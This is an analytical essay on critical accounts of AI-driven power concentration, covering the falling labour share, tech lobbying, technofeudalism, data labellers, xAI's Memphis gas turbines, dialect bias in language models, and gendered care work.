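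Capital accumulation is a doubtful explanation for China's dominance in critical minerals. Akimitsu finds that refining is more concentrated than the deposits are, so the dominance comes from building refineries, which industrial policy can influence, rather than from geology. The rivalry between states also appears in the development of advanced models, which is very dispersed across firms, with a concentration index near 500. The index by country is much higher, and rose from 2,977 in 2023 to about 5,539 in the first half of 2026, because nearly all the developers are American or Chinese.

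### Wages and capital

*Inhuman Power* makes stronger claims about automation than most critics do. Dyer-Witheford and colleagues expect AI, which they call the "means of cognition", to become part of the infrastructure of the whole economy, as railways and electricity did. For now, companies need people to produce and clean data, but they write that the aim is to give capital "unprecedented independence from labour". The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, whom O'Neill and colleagues quote, predicts that rich people will use AI to replace workers, which will make a few people much richer and most people poorer. He blames capitalism for this rather than AI.

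This argument is close to Hadshar's about labour leverage, although she does not start from Marx. Critics also disagree about it. The AI Now Institute doubts that AI works well enough to do much of what its makers promise, and it worries more that employers will use AI to watch workers and devalue their skills. Dyer-Witheford and colleagues complain that critics who dwell on the human labour hidden behind AI underestimate the technology. Both could be right at different times, but someone who thinks that AI mostly fails cannot also expect it to free owners from needing workers.

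In the United States, the labour share was 53.0 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). This figure covers only businesses outside farming, which produce about three quarters of GDP. Across the whole economy, employees' pay came to 49.6 per cent of gross domestic income, while corporate profits reached a record share, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Real hourly pay still rose by 1.0 per cent over the year, but output per hour rose by 2.1 per cent.

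AI can have caused very little of the long decline in workers' share of income. In *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, Phillips (2026) shows that the share of business income going to workers reached 66.2 per cent at the end of 1960 and has mostly stayed between 54 and 57 per cent since 2010, years before people used chatbots at work. Michael Barr, a governor of the Federal Reserve, dates the start of the fall to 2001, according to EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026). In *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low*, Roytburg (2026) interviews the economist Gregory Daco, who thinks that even the recent improvement in productivity predates AI.

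Economists disagree about why workers' share of economic output has fallen. International Business Times' *American Workers Are Getting The Smallest Share Of Economic Output* (2026) mentions weaker bargaining power, automation, and changes in how businesses record income. The last could lower the measured share without anyone losing money, for example if a small-firm owner starts taking her earnings as profit instead of salary.

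Akimitsu cites a study in which the economist Simcha Barkai separated the normal return on machines and buildings from pure profit, which is what remains after a firm has paid for its labour and capital. If machines had simply replaced workers, the return on machines should have absorbed the income that workers lost. Instead, it fell along with the labour share, while pure profit rose. This suggests that firms gained the power to charge more than their costs. The finding supports the critics' suspicion of large companies, but the explanation it suggests does not require automation.

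We can infer little from any of this about what more capable AI will do. In a July 2026 speech, *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, Barr (2026) raised the possibility that AI will make workers more productive and help those on lower and middle incomes most. The falling labour share proves neither him nor Hinton right, but it does show that income can shift towards owners for decades in a democracy without anyone stopping it.

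### Who loses when income shifts

How a falling labour share affects a group depends on what the group owns. A group that earns 10 per cent of all wages but owns only 2 per cent of capital might be the low-paid, a racial group, or the women of a country where wealth is even less equal than pay. If the labour share is 60 per cent, this group receives 6.8 per cent of national income (10 per cent of 60 plus 2 per cent of 40).

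If the labour share then falls to 40 per cent, the group receives 10 per cent of that 40 and 2 per cent of the remaining 60, or 5.2 per cent in total. Because 6.8 divided by 5.2 is about 1.31, national output must grow by about 31 per cent for the group to be as well off as before. At 2.3 per cent a year, the growth rate of American business output in the year to the third quarter of 2026, this would take almost twelve years, by which time everyone else would be a third richer on average.

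The general rule is:

*change in the group's share of income = amount of income shifted × (its share of capital − its share of wages)*

In this example, 20 percentage points of income move from labour to capital. The group owns 2 per cent of capital and earns 10 per cent of wages, so it loses 8 per cent of the amount shifted, or 1.6 points. A group that earned 5 per cent of wages and owned 30 per cent of capital would gain 5 points from the same shift, and a group with equal shares of both would neither gain nor lose. Under the actual American decline in labour's share, from 66.2 to 53.0 per cent, the first group would have lost about one point.

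The rule assumes that all income comes from wages or capital, that everyone earns the same return on capital, and that the group's shares of wages and capital stay fixed. It also ignores taxes and benefits. The assumption about wages may well be too optimistic. If automation hit the group's jobs hardest and cut its share of wages from 10 to 8 per cent, it would receive 4.4 per cent of national income, and output would have to grow by about 55 per cent to compensate. The assumption about returns may also be too optimistic, since a family with savings in a bank account will earn a lower return than a shareholder in a successful AI company.

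The group could also buy capital. To keep its 6.8 per cent, it would need to own about 4.7 per cent of all capital, more than twice its initial share, and would have to find the money while its income was falling. Alternatively, a government could tax capital and pay the group 1.6 per cent of national income each year. Either would restore the group's income but not its leverage, and the tax would last only as long as the owners of capital could not get it repealed.

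### Political influence

The economist Luigi Zingales, whose work Akimitsu summarises, argues that firms which dominate a market have the money and expertise to gain political influence, and are eager to do so because they have a lot to lose from a change in the rules. In his account, they can then use this influence to stay dominant.

Hart-Landsberg (2026), in *Tech billionaires, the AI threat and resistance*, applies a Marxist version of this to Silicon Valley. He credits its billionaires with securing corporate tax cuts, subsidies for chipmakers and data centres, favourable trade policies and more fossil fuel production. But he also says their success owes much to President Trump largely sharing their agenda, so it is unclear how much their spending influenced these policies. Oil companies have long wanted more fossil fuel production, and Republicans cut corporate taxes before the AI boom.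 To show that the technology companies' wealth made the difference, someone would need to find policies that changed after they spent money and probably would not have changed otherwise.

The AI Now Institute's evidence from local politics is more persuasive. The institute describes how companies make state and local governments compete to offer them tax breaks, and how utilities offer the companies cheap electricity under special contracts. Regulators must approve some of these contracts, but they tend to do so at hearings where nobody objects, with many of the terms confidential. Dahl would have found no conflict here, but Bachrach and Baratz would have, since households can hardly object to terms that they are not allowed to read.

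Wealth has also failed in some cases. In 2024 a federal court found that Google held an illegal monopoly over internet search, a ruling the AI Now Institute itself counts as a major victory. In spiked's *AI is ushering in a techno-feudal future* (2026), the columnist Joel Kotkin points out that employees of leading AI firms have given about $2 million to Democrats this year, almost ten times as much as to Republicans. These donations complicate the idea that the industry is united behind Trump, but they are weak evidence about the owners, because owners have far more to give than their staff and can also lobby ministers, fund research or threaten to build elsewhere.

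Nobody has a good overall measure of concentrated AI power. *The AI Power Disparity Index* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2025) proposes one that would track how much power different groups have over AI, but so far it develops only the underlying concepts. It warns against treating power as a matter of resources such as money. The same warning applies to the supply-chain index and the labour share, which measure what companies own and earn rather than what they can make other people do. The claim that AI wealth buys political protection is plausible, but it has the least systematic evidence of any part of the accumulation argument.

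### Capitalism or technofeudalism

Some writers think the system has changed so much that "capitalism" is the wrong word. The economist Yanis Varoufakis has popularised the term "technofeudalism" for an economy in which the owners of digital platforms earn more from rent, charged for access to something others cannot do without, than from profit on goods sold in competition. Kotkin uses similar language from a different political direction. He compares technology executives to the barons who confronted King John at Runnymede in 1215, and Trump to the weak king.

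Parts of the AI industry do look like this. In 2025, Microsoft's position resembled that of a medieval lord who took a share of the harvest and owned the only mill. Under the terms that applied that year, OpenAI paid Microsoft more than $1 billion a year for services and owed it a fifth of its revenue. Microsoft's was also the only cloud through which other businesses could get OpenAI's models.

Microsoft and its rivals behave as though they must spend hundreds of billions of dollars to keep their customers, which feudal lords did not have to do to keep their peasants. They also employ people for wages and lose business to cheaper competitors, and users of OpenRouter can switch to another company's model in a moment. Rent has always existed within capitalism, so its presence does not make an economy feudal. If the owners of AI could simply collect rent, competition would no longer force them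 to reinvest, and the first step of the accumulation argument would fail. Their spending is good evidence that competition still forces them to reinvest, at least for now.

Kotkin makes the stronger claim that the elite technology companies are far more powerful than any state except China. He notes that Apple, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon are each worth more than Italy or Canada. If he is comparing market value with GDP, he is comparing the price investors put on all of a company's expected future profits with what a country produces in a single year. States also have powers that companies lack, such as taxing and imprisoning people. The AI Now Institute, a critic of these companies, describes them as giving in to the Trump administration's political demands. In April 2025, Trump angrily phoned Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, after learning that the company had considered showing customers how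 much tariffs added to prices.

The question may also matter less than the two sides suppose. Robinson saw capitalism as an extension of feudal social relations, so lords and dependants within capitalism would not be surprising under his theory.

### Would another economic system avoid the danger?

For a 2024 cover story in the socialist magazine Jacobin, the journalist Garrison Lovely talked to some three dozen people on various sides of the AI debate. He presented the struggle over AI as one of capitalism against humanity. He wrote that AI that could do any job would be the ideal worker for owners, since it would never join a union and its only cost would be computing. He also took the risk of human extinction seriously and argued that the left had been wrong to ignore it.

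One reader replied that other systems would do no better. The Soviet Union was not capitalist, but it built nuclear and biological weapons, and in 1980 it spent a larger share of its GDP on research and development than the United States. It was also careless with what it built. Anthrax escaped from a weapons plant at Sverdlovsk in 1979, and the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986. In China, probably the second most capable country in AI, the industry follows priorities set largely by the state. The philosopher David Chalmers had made a similar point to Lovely, that socialist societies would also feel strong pressure to build very capable AI.

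Another reader thought that capitalism does make a difference, because AI progress depends on accumulating computers, and private owners who expect to profit from computers will buy as many as they can. A central planner could decide to spend a fifth of GDP on them, but would gain little personally. The first reader accepted that capitalism probably speeds up AI, but still thought the difference too small for the economic system to be the main way of understanding the danger. Lovely answered that a government has to weigh growth against stability and popular support, while a firm can pursue profit and leave others to bear the risk.

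They were arguing mostly about how fast dangerous AI will arrive. The Soviet example is a stronger objection to the critics' account of concentrated power. The Soviet leadership controlled the factories, the newspapers and the army, far more than any technology company controls, and it gained that control by abolishing private capital. China is a less clear example because it has profit-seeking firms, billionaires and fierce competition, as well as a ruling party that can overrule them. Still, its control of gallium shows a state gaining power over the AI industry by means other than a company's pursuit of profit.

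Capital accumulation is only one way for power over AI to concentrate. Critics can accept this and keep most of their account of Microsoft or Google, but they cannot infer that ending private ownership would end the danger. O'Neill and colleagues mention nationalising AI development as one option. If a government did that, its leaders would hold the power that is now divided among several rival companies.

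The argument about labour leverage applies under any of these systems. Soviet rulers could ban strikes, but they still needed miners, engineers and soldiers, and shortages of willing labour troubled them to the end. A state that owned machines able to do all this work would need its citizens as little as a company would. Private ownership and competition affect how soon such machines arrive and who owns them first, but they do not explain why the owner would be so hard to restrain.

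## How do critics bring race into the argument?

No matter who owns powerful AI, many of its harms will fall on other people. Critics who write about race argue that these harms fall mainly on the people whom slavery, empire and segregation put at the bottom of society. Some also argue that the owners of AI need those people to stay there.

These claims require different evidence. AI power has racially unequal effects if it harms some racial groups more than others or benefits them less. AI power depends on race if its owners would have less of it without racial hierarchy. For example, an airport beside a Black neighbourhood exposes mostly Black people to its noise, so its effects are racially unequal. But the airlines' business depends on race only if white residents would have kept the airport out, because otherwise the airlines would sell just as many tickets beside a white neighbourhood.

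### Babbage and the plantation

Whittaker's *Origin Stories* traces computing back to the control of enslaved workers. It focuses on Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed mechanical computers in the early nineteenth century and wrote a well-known book on running factories. Whittaker argues that his machines and his management theories both carried over methods that planters had developed.

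Planters in the British West Indies divided work into small tasks, watched their workers closely and kept written records of what they produced. Babbage advised factory owners to collect much the same data, such as how many workers a task needed, how fast they worked and what tools they used. He also noticed that an employer who splits a skilled job into parts can pay less for the simple ones.

Babbage's machines relied on the same division of labour. After the French Revolution, the engineer Gaspard de Prony had to produce a huge set of mathematical tables and could not find enough mathematicians. He had a few experts write the instructions and sixty to eighty clerks do the sums. Many of the clerks were hairdressers who had lost their aristocratic customers. Babbage designed his Difference Engine to do the clerks' work. For the later Analytical Engine, he borrowed punched cards from the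 Jacquard loom, which used them to control weaving patterns.

Whittaker has good evidence for the French and weaving connections, but less for the plantation one. De Prony took his idea from Adam Smith's *The Wealth of Nations*, and Babbage gathered his material by touring workshops in Britain and Europe. Plantation manuals and ready-made account books circulated among British businessmen, so Babbage could easily have known about plantation methods. But Whittaker does not show that he or Smith took anything from those methods, and she writes that Babbage's work reproduced them "knowingly or not". She concedes that his engagement with slavery was "much thinner" than his engagement with workers' revolts. Her main evidence that he engaged with slavery is a note in one of his books that refers to testimony about its cruelty. The article that printed the testimony also included concerns that Britain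 would produce less than countries that still used slaves.

Resemblance alone is weak evidence, because anyone who has to supervise hundreds of unwilling people will probably end up counting and timing them. Whittaker also reads too much into some of the engineering. Babbage wanted his engines to print their results, and she calls this "unequivocally" a mechanism for watching the operator. But printing also helps to catch errors, as she acknowledges. Errors in navigational tables sank ships, so catching them seems reason enough to want a printer.

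Even if Whittaker is right about this history, it does not establish what computers do now. The Jacquard loom, which ran on punched cards, displaced workers, but a hospital that later kept its records on punched cards was not oppressing weavers. To find out whether warehouse software controls people as overseers did, researchers have to study who sets the pace in the warehouse and what happens to workers who refuse it. Whittaker warns that there is "no easy equivalence" between plantation slavery and factory work, and Babbage intended his methods for white English workers. Her history therefore helps to explain why employers use computers to control workers in general, but not why some racial groups now have worse jobs than others.

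In one remark, Babbage anticipated the fear that AI will remove workers' leverage. He argued that strikes do not benefit workers, because they give employers more reason to invest in machines that can replace the strikers.

### Data workers

Much of the work behind AI is split up in the way Babbage advised for skilled jobs. Developers need people to label images, sort text and check a model's answers, and platforms break this work into tasks that may take only seconds. Muldoon and Wu describe an international division of labour in which the stable, well-paid jobs are in Western technology hubs and the insecure, dangerous ones are in poorer countries.

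Critics consider this concentration of power colonial. They follow Quijano, who thought that colonial rule worked by controlling the economy, political authority, gender and sexuality, and knowledge, and by assigning people positions by race. They also claim that AI's supply chain continues colonial trade.

The critics' main example is Sama, a San Francisco firm that employed Kenyans to label text for OpenAI so that ChatGPT would produce less abusive content. A 2023 news investigation reported that the workers took home between $1.32 and $1.44 an hour. The minimum wage for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52, though the gap may be smaller if that minimum is before tax. The workers spent nine-hour shifts reading descriptions of child abuse, murder and torture, and some said the work had scarred them mentally. Sama says it has lifted 50,000 people in East Africa out of poverty. That could be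 true even if the work was harmful and badly paid, since many of the alternatives may have been worse.

Sama's workers at least had contracts, whereas most people who label data on large platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk are independent contractors who earn a small fee per task.

Fraser's distinction between exploitation and expropriation depends partly on whether people can enforce their rights. In one of her examples, Manchester's cotton mills paid wages to English workers but spun cotton grown by enslaved people in Mississippi, so expropriating one group made it more profitable to exploit the other. By her definitions, Sama mostly exploited its workers, because it hired them under contract and paid them. But their pay covered their hours, not lasting damage to their minds. A Kenyan worker who wanted compensation from OpenAI would also have to pursue a company on another continent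 that had never employed her. She is therefore closer to being expropriated than an engineer in San Francisco who read the same material.

Outside the United States, the largest numbers of these workers live in India, Pakistan, Bangladesh, Indonesia and the Philippines, all of which are former colonies. Empire is part of the reason wages are low in these countries and many people in several of them speak English. An economist might reply that companies simply go wherever wages are low and people have internet access, and that the large number of American workers does not fit a colonial explanation. But the two explanations are compatible, and neither requires anyone at OpenAI to think about race.

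Low wages save AI companies money, but the largest companies could manage without the savings. Muldoon and Wu cite an estimate that the market for outsourced data labelling would exceed $1 billion by 2023. If the price of all that work had risen tenfold, the extra $9 billion would have equalled 5 per cent of what Big Tech spent on data centres in 2024. Paying Kenyans an American wage would probably make little difference to the power of Microsoft or Google, though a start-up with little money might depend much more on cheap labelling.

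Muldoon and Wu expect demand for data labeling to last because customers keep asking AI to do new things. If they are wrong and models learn to label their own data, the exploitation of the workers in Nairobi will end only because their labor is no longer needed.

### Minerals, data and knowledge

The claim about the supply chain fits some materials better than others. Africa produces 60 per cent of the world's tantalum, a metal used in electronics. Mining in the Democratic Republic of Congo has polluted rivers and attracted violence, and people living near the mines often benefit least from them. But China, which European powers once exploited, now dominates the supply of gallium, and a Taiwanese company packages most advanced chips. Mexico has barred private companies from mining its lithium. Muldoon and Wu admit that China has its own expansionist policies and that a simple division between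 the West and everyone else is inadequate. Their phrase "inextricably linked" is therefore too strong for the supply chain as a whole.

Some critics describe data as another raw material that powerful countries take from weaker ones. E-International Relations' *Between Knowledge and Value* calls this a new form of racialised dispossession, although it rejects the idea that "data colonialism" is a new historical era. Colonies supplied land and labour, but rulers also used them to try out methods of government. The article argues that organisations have similarly tested biometric identification on refugees and other displaced people, who cannot easily refuse.

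This is a good argument about fingerprints and border controls, but a poor one about the text used to train chatbots. Much of that text comes from websites such as Wikipedia and Reddit, whose contributors tend to be young, white, male and American, as Muldoon and Wu point out. If copying people's writing without paying them is expropriation, most of the people expropriated may well be white.

Muldoon and Wu also object that datasets leave out most of the world. In ImageNet, an image collection widely used by researchers, 45 per cent of the images came from the United States and only about 1 per cent each from China and India. A developer cannot take both too much and too little data from India for the same dataset, but it could collect refugees' fingerprints for one product and ignore their languages in another.

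Writers on decolonial AI, who want to free the technology from colonial patterns of ownership and thought, want colonised peoples to have control as well as inclusion. Māori groups, for example, have developed language tools that they own themselves, along with rules to protect their data. A company that wanted to improve its coverage of the Māori language would then need their permission. Sabelo Mhlambi goes further and criticises the Western idea of a person as a separate, rational individual, preferring Ubuntu, an African philosophy that emphasises people's connections with one another.

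Muldoon and Wu have reasonable evidence that early systems favoured Western ideas. In 2022 OpenAI reported that its image generator DALL-E 2 overrepresented Western concepts and people who looked white. The claim that AI in general is Western is harder to defend now that Chinese models are used more than American ones on OpenRouter. A Chinese model may still have learned Western assumptions from English text, but someone would have to test for that.

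### Gas turbines in Memphis

Elon Musk's company xAI, now part of SpaceX, opened a data centre in southwest Memphis, Tennessee, in September 2024. It ran gas turbines there before applying for the air pollution permits it needed. In Boxtown, the nearest neighbourhood, 90 per cent of residents are Black and the median household income is $37,000, according to the Center for Health Journalism's *The AI data center boom will harm the health of communities*. In January 2026, the Environmental Protection Agency ruled that xAI had used 35 turbines illegally.

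The effect on Boxtown's air is less clear than the breach of the rules. In The Conversation's *Air quality analysis reveals minimal changes after xAI data center opens*, University of Memphis researchers report using a computer model and the company's emissions figures to estimate that the turbines would raise fine particle pollution by about 1 per cent, in an area where it already exceeded the national limit. Satellite data showed no significant change in fine particles after the site opened, and two days of ground measurements roughly matched the model.

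Results from a team at the University of Tennessee, Knoxville, sound much worse. *We Are the Last of the Forgotten* (Chow, 2025), a TIME investigation, reports the team's satellite analysis of nitrogen dioxide. Average levels rose 3 per cent, but peak levels rose 79 per cent beside the data centre and 9 per cent in Boxtown.

The studies are compatible because they measured different pollutants and the Knoxville team emphasised peaks. Air can become slightly dirtier on average but much dirtier on a few days. Both studies have weaknesses. The Memphis team relied partly on the company's own figures and assumed that the turbines never malfunctioned, while comparing the air before and after the opening cannot easily separate the turbines' effect from that of the weather or other factories. The neighbourhoods closest to the site also have no permanent monitors. The evidence that Boxtown was already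 badly polluted is therefore stronger than the evidence that xAI made it much worse.

xAI's second Memphis data centre, Colossus 2, gets its power from a much larger plant just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. The NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, sued in April 2026, alleging that xAI had installed at least 27 turbines there without permits. By July, state regulators had counted 69, according to Gaffney, in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI’s Colossus*.

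Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk’s Colossus 2 data center installed 59 natural gas turbines* summarises a Reuters analysis of who lives nearby. On the Tennessee side, 94 per cent of people within five miles are Black, compared with 52 per cent in the rest of the county. On the Mississippi side, the figures are 46 and 33 per cent. Reuters also estimated that 30 of the turbines, running at capacity, could emit 2,500 tons of nitrogen oxides a year. The law requires a permit above 100 tons. The estimate does not show how much pollution people have breathed.

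Mississippi's regulator had told xAI that the turbines needed no permits because they sat on trailers and would stay for less than a year. Stan (2026) reports in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* that a federal judge rejected that view on 30 October 2026 and refused to dismiss the case. The court has not yet decided on any penalties.

The NAACP seeks up to $124,426 a day for each violation. If the court counted each of the 27 turbines as one violation a day, xAI would owe about $1.2 billion for a full year. Gaffney cites an estimate that AI data centres can earn at least $10 million a year per megawatt, or about $5 billion for the 495 megawatts in the lawsuit. That figure is revenue, not profit, and courts often impose less than the maximum penalty. Still, a company that expected to pay the full penalty might well decide to build first and contest the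 violations later, and it would have the same incentive in a white suburb.

Reuters pointed to a study of redlining, the former practice by which American banks refused to lend in certain districts, many of them Black. Those districts still have more air pollution. Reuters did not report that xAI had deliberately chosen Black neighbourhoods, but a company in a hurry may look for industrial land where nobody is likely to delay it, and the history of redlining has put a lot of such land beside Black homes. Income matters too. Gaffney describes a family in a mixed-income part of Southaven who live with a constant droning noise and do not think they could afford to move on a landscaper's pay of $21 an hour.

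Memphis is therefore strong evidence that the harms of AI fall unequally by race. It would also be evidence of dependence if xAI could not have built so quickly beside white neighbourhoods. Researchers could test this by comparing similar industrial sites across the country to see whether AI companies waited for permits more often where the neighbours were white.

The residents are not powerless, since their lawsuit has survived a motion to dismiss. But xAI has the support of the federal government. In June the Justice Department also asked the court to dismiss the case, and a Pentagon official said under oath that xAI's model Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models suitable for national security work. The court refused that request too. A government that relies on a company's AI has a reason to excuse what the company does to its neighbours, whatever their race.

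### Dialect and bias audits

Unlike pollution, which harms people who live near the machines, a biased model can harm anyone it is used to judge. *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) tested several language models, the newest of which was GPT-4. The researchers gave the models pairs of short texts with the same meaning, one in African American English and the other in standard American English, and asked about each text's writer without mentioning race.

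The models matched speakers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In imaginary trials where the only evidence was something the defendant had said, they convicted about 69 per cent of these speakers and 62 per cent of the others. In imaginary murder cases, they sentenced about 28 per cent of the African American English speakers to death and 23 per cent of the others.

When the researchers asked about Black people directly, the newer models were mostly complimentary. Their developers had trained them to avoid openly racist statements, but the prejudice about dialect remained, and an auditor who asked only direct questions would have missed it. GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these percentages may not describe current models, although researchers could run the same test on them.

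Concentration can make a bias like this more harmful. If a hundred employers each have their own prejudices, an applicant rejected by one may still be hired by another. If they all use the same model to sort applications, they may all reject her. But a developer that fixed the model would fix it for all hundred employers at once, which a campaign against prejudiced managers could not do.

Critics complain that such audits explain too little. *Shaping the Future of Generative AI for Black Communities* (Smith, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 91 computing papers on generative AI and Black people, two thirds of them from 2025. Thirty papers gave no cause for the harms they found, and 55 attributed the harms to biased training data without explaining why the data were biased. By contrast, 25 of 28 articles and reports for the general public attributed the harms to current institutions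 and policies.

Only four of the papers asked Black people what they needed from AI. One study of financial advice tried to test models on African American English, but its invented sentences were exaggerated stereotypes.

The comparison is a little unfair, because Smith and colleagues searched computing publications, where authors are expected to test systems, and left out the social sciences. They also write that no paper recommended regulation, although their table lists five that did. But they are right that the remedy depends on the cause. A developer can fix the problem by cleaning the data if the data are the only cause, but if employers and courts already treat speakers of African American English worse, even a model trained on perfectly clean data will leave most of the harm in place.

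### Wynter's "Man"

Smith and colleagues draw on the Jamaican writer and philosopher Sylvia Wynter, who thought the problem went deeper than data or institutions. In *Unsettling the Coloniality of Being/Power/Truth/Freedom* (2003), she argues that Western thinkers described one kind of person, whom she calls "Man", as if he represented all human beings. In her account, the Man of the Renaissance was a rational citizen, and Europeans regarded the people they conquered or enslaved as irrational. From the nineteenth century, Man was a successful competitor in the economy, and the poor, the jobless and especially Black people were seen as rejected by evolution.

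AI researchers often write about "human-level" AI, "human values" and dangers to "humanity". A reader of Wynter would ask which humans they mean. Muldoon and Wu cite research by Stephen Cave and Kanta Dihal, who argue that people imagine intelligent machines as white because they associate intelligence, professionalism and power with white people. The question also applies to expert surveys such as the Delphi study of AI risks, which included hardly anyone from Africa, where nearly a fifth of the world's people live.

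Wynter's account interprets five centuries of thought, so no experiment could prove or refute the whole of it. But readers can use it to check whether a definition leaves people out. Stead and Hobbs, for example, count a concentration of power as extreme only if it severely disempowers a majority of people. American slavery would not have met that condition in 1860, when slaveholders had almost unlimited power over about 4 million of the country's 31 million people, or one in eight.

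Stead and Hobbs could fairly reply that they are defining one danger, not ranking injustices. But their definition could still mislead people who use it to decide what to prevent. For example, a government might use AI to take every right from an eighth of its citizens while the rest lived much as before, and someone who worked only on extreme concentration would have no reason to study that case.

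Wynter's argument does not show that the owners of AI profit from a narrow idea of the human, and they may even lose by it. For example, a company whose voice assistant cannot understand African American English has a worse product and fewer customers. Excluded people, including abolitionists, have also found the word "humanity" useful, and Wynter herself wanted to broaden the idea of the human rather than abandon it.

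### Wealth, wages and exposed jobs

The rule for shifts from labour to capital gives a rough idea of how automation could affect racial inequality. In 2022, median family wealth was $285,000 for white families, $61,600 for Hispanic families and $44,900 for Black families, according to the Federal Reserve's Survey of Consumer Finances. Black households own only about 3 per cent of all household wealth in the United States but earn a larger share of wages, probably roughly 10 per cent. That estimate is based on Black people making up about 13 per cent of American workers and a typical Black full-time worker earning about four fifths of the national median.

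Suppose the labour share falls from 60 to 40 per cent of national income. The change for Black Americans is then:

*20 × (3% − 10%) = −1.4 percentage points*

Black families' share of national income would fall from 7.2 to 5.8 per cent, and output would have to grow by about 24 per cent to leave them as well off as before. The loss could easily be larger, because only 39 per cent of Black families owned any shares in 2022, compared with about two thirds of white families, and owning a house does not give a family a share of AI companies' profits.

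Group averages hide differences within each group, however. At a return of 5 per cent, the median white family's wealth of $285,000 would bring in about $14,000 a year, and the median Black family's $44,900 about $2,200. The white family would be better off, but neither could live on that income if wages disappeared. Most white wealth belongs to a rich minority of white people, which is one reason some socialists put class before race.

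In the United States, however, Asian and white workers are more exposed to AI in their jobs than Black and Hispanic workers, at least to the kind that reads, writes and analyses. Kochhar (2023), in the Pew Research Center's *Which U.S. Workers Are More Exposed to AI on Their Jobs?*, estimated that AI could take over or assist with the most important activities in the jobs of 24 per cent of Asian workers, 20 per cent of white workers, 15 per cent of Black workers and 13 per cent of Hispanic workers. Exposed workers will not necessarily lose their jobs, since AI may make them more productive and better paid.

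Even in the worst case for exposed workers, Black workers' lower exposure would offset little of the loss from the shift to capital. If every highly exposed job vanished and nobody who lost one found another, Black workers would keep 85 per cent of their jobs, compared with 81 per cent for American workers as a whole. The Black share of wages would rise from 10 to about 10.5 per cent, or slightly more because exposed jobs tend to pay well. If labour received 40 per cent of national income, that rise would add 0.2 points of national income, compared with the 1.4 points lost.

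Other forecasts contradict the idea that Black workers are safer. Smith and colleagues quote a business article that says Black Americans are overrepresented in four sectors where a lot of automation is likely. The forecasts may differ because they are about different machines. Software that drafts contracts threatens office jobs, while robots that drive, cook or pack boxes threaten other jobs. If the software comes first, white and Asian professionals may lose their jobs earlier, but they will generally have more savings to live on.

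### Do the owners of AI need racial hierarchy?

Robinson thought that capitalism required racial hierarchy. Fraser is sympathetic to much of his argument but less sure on this point. In *Is Capitalism Necessarily Racist?*, she argues that earlier forms of capitalism needed a group of people to expropriate and used race to mark them out. Today, debt and insecure work allow companies to expropriate and exploit the same people, including many white people. She concludes that capitalism without racism has become possible in principle, although she does not expect it in practice.

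The evidence about AI fits her view better than Robinson's. The wealth figures, the Memphis turbines and the dialect audit all point to actual or likely racially unequal effects. Data work comes closest to showing dependence, because companies profit from wage differences that empire helped to create, but the sums are small compared with their spending on data centres. Whittaker makes a larger claim about dependence from history, and Wynter makes one from philosophy, but neither shows that any AI company would be weaker in a racially equal world.

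Racial hierarchy might matter more to politics than to profits. Whittaker argues that English factory workers could count as "free" because they were compared with enslaved Black people. People who value their position above another group may be slower to join that group against their common employer or ruler. If a coup succeeds by keeping people from resisting together, as some researchers think, a racially divided country should be easier to take over. This is the most plausible way AI-enabled power concentration could depend on race, but it is still a hypothesis with no known example.

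Advanced AI could also make racial division less useful to the people in charge. An employer who needs workers may gain by setting them against one another, and a ruler who needs soldiers may recruit from one group to control the rest. Someone with enough obedient machines would need neither workers nor soldiers. This change alone would not benefit Black Americans, because they would still have about 3 per cent of the country's wealth, and their wages would no longer make up for it.

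## How do critics bring gender into the argument and join it to class and race?

Even if machines replaced workers and soldiers, people might still have to raise children and nurse the sick. Women do most of that work, much of it unpaid, and feminist critics argue that AI companies depend on it. They also object that men own, fund and build most AI, and that some AI products help men humiliate or control women.

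Klein and D'Ignazio offer a framework that asks AI researchers to examine power, challenge it, rethink binaries and hierarchies, take emotion and bodily experience seriously, draw on many perspectives, consider context and make labour visible. They also propose principles on the environment and consent. In their view, "Racial capitalism is also always gendered capitalism", because wage gaps, property laws, debt and a lack of reproductive rights keep women poor, and companies profit from cheap labour. They rely on Marxist feminists such as Angela Davis and Silvia Federici for this claim, and do not estimate how much any AI company gains from women's poverty.

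One of D'Ignazio's projects shows how the principles can work. She worked with activists across the Americas who record the murders of women, and together they built software to find relevant news reports. The activists refused to automate the whole job because no single definition of these murders fitted every case, and because they saw keeping the records as a way to honour the dead. Human rights groups around the world now use the software. But it is a small program, and Klein and D'Ignazio concede that outsiders have much less influence over large language models.

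### Care and support work

Unpaid care affects women's careers as well as their income. In *When AI Met Gender*, a King's College London report, Seo and Chung argue that it leads employers to undervalue "women's work" and leaves women less time to learn new skills, including how to use AI. A woman who looks after a parent in the evenings may fall behind a male colleague who has that time to experiment with the latest model.

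AI companies need somebody to do care work, but not necessarily women who do it for nothing. If an engineer earns $500,000 and a full-time nanny costs $80,000, the family can pay for it and still be rich. Free childcare matters more to a data labeller in Nairobi, who might not be able to take a job at $1.40 an hour without it, but labelling is a small part of AI companies' costs. Universities, armies and bakeries also rely on unpaid care, so it cannot explain why AI companies in particular have become so powerful.

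Care work has sometimes given women leverage. On 24 October 1975, about 90 per cent of Iceland's women refused to work, including at home. Schools and shops closed, and fathers had to take their children to the office. Parliament passed a sex equality law the following year. The strike disrupted business partly because employers needed the fathers as well as the mothers.

An owner whose machines did all the work would no longer need workers, and so would have no selfish reason to want other people's children to be healthy or able to read. Unpaid carers would then lose leverage even if no machine could provide the care they do. This loss of leverage is the most direct link between the argument about care and concentrated power.

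Paid carers might keep their leverage longer than other workers. According to the Freedom Socialist Party's *AI* (2026), the American union National Nurses United says that caring for people "cannot and should not ever be automated". The claim that care cannot be automated is a forecast, and nurses have an interest in it being true. If it is true, a nurses' strike could still frighten the richest patients after every other strike had become harmless. But a small ruling group would need only enough nurses to look after itself.

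### Founders, investors and staff

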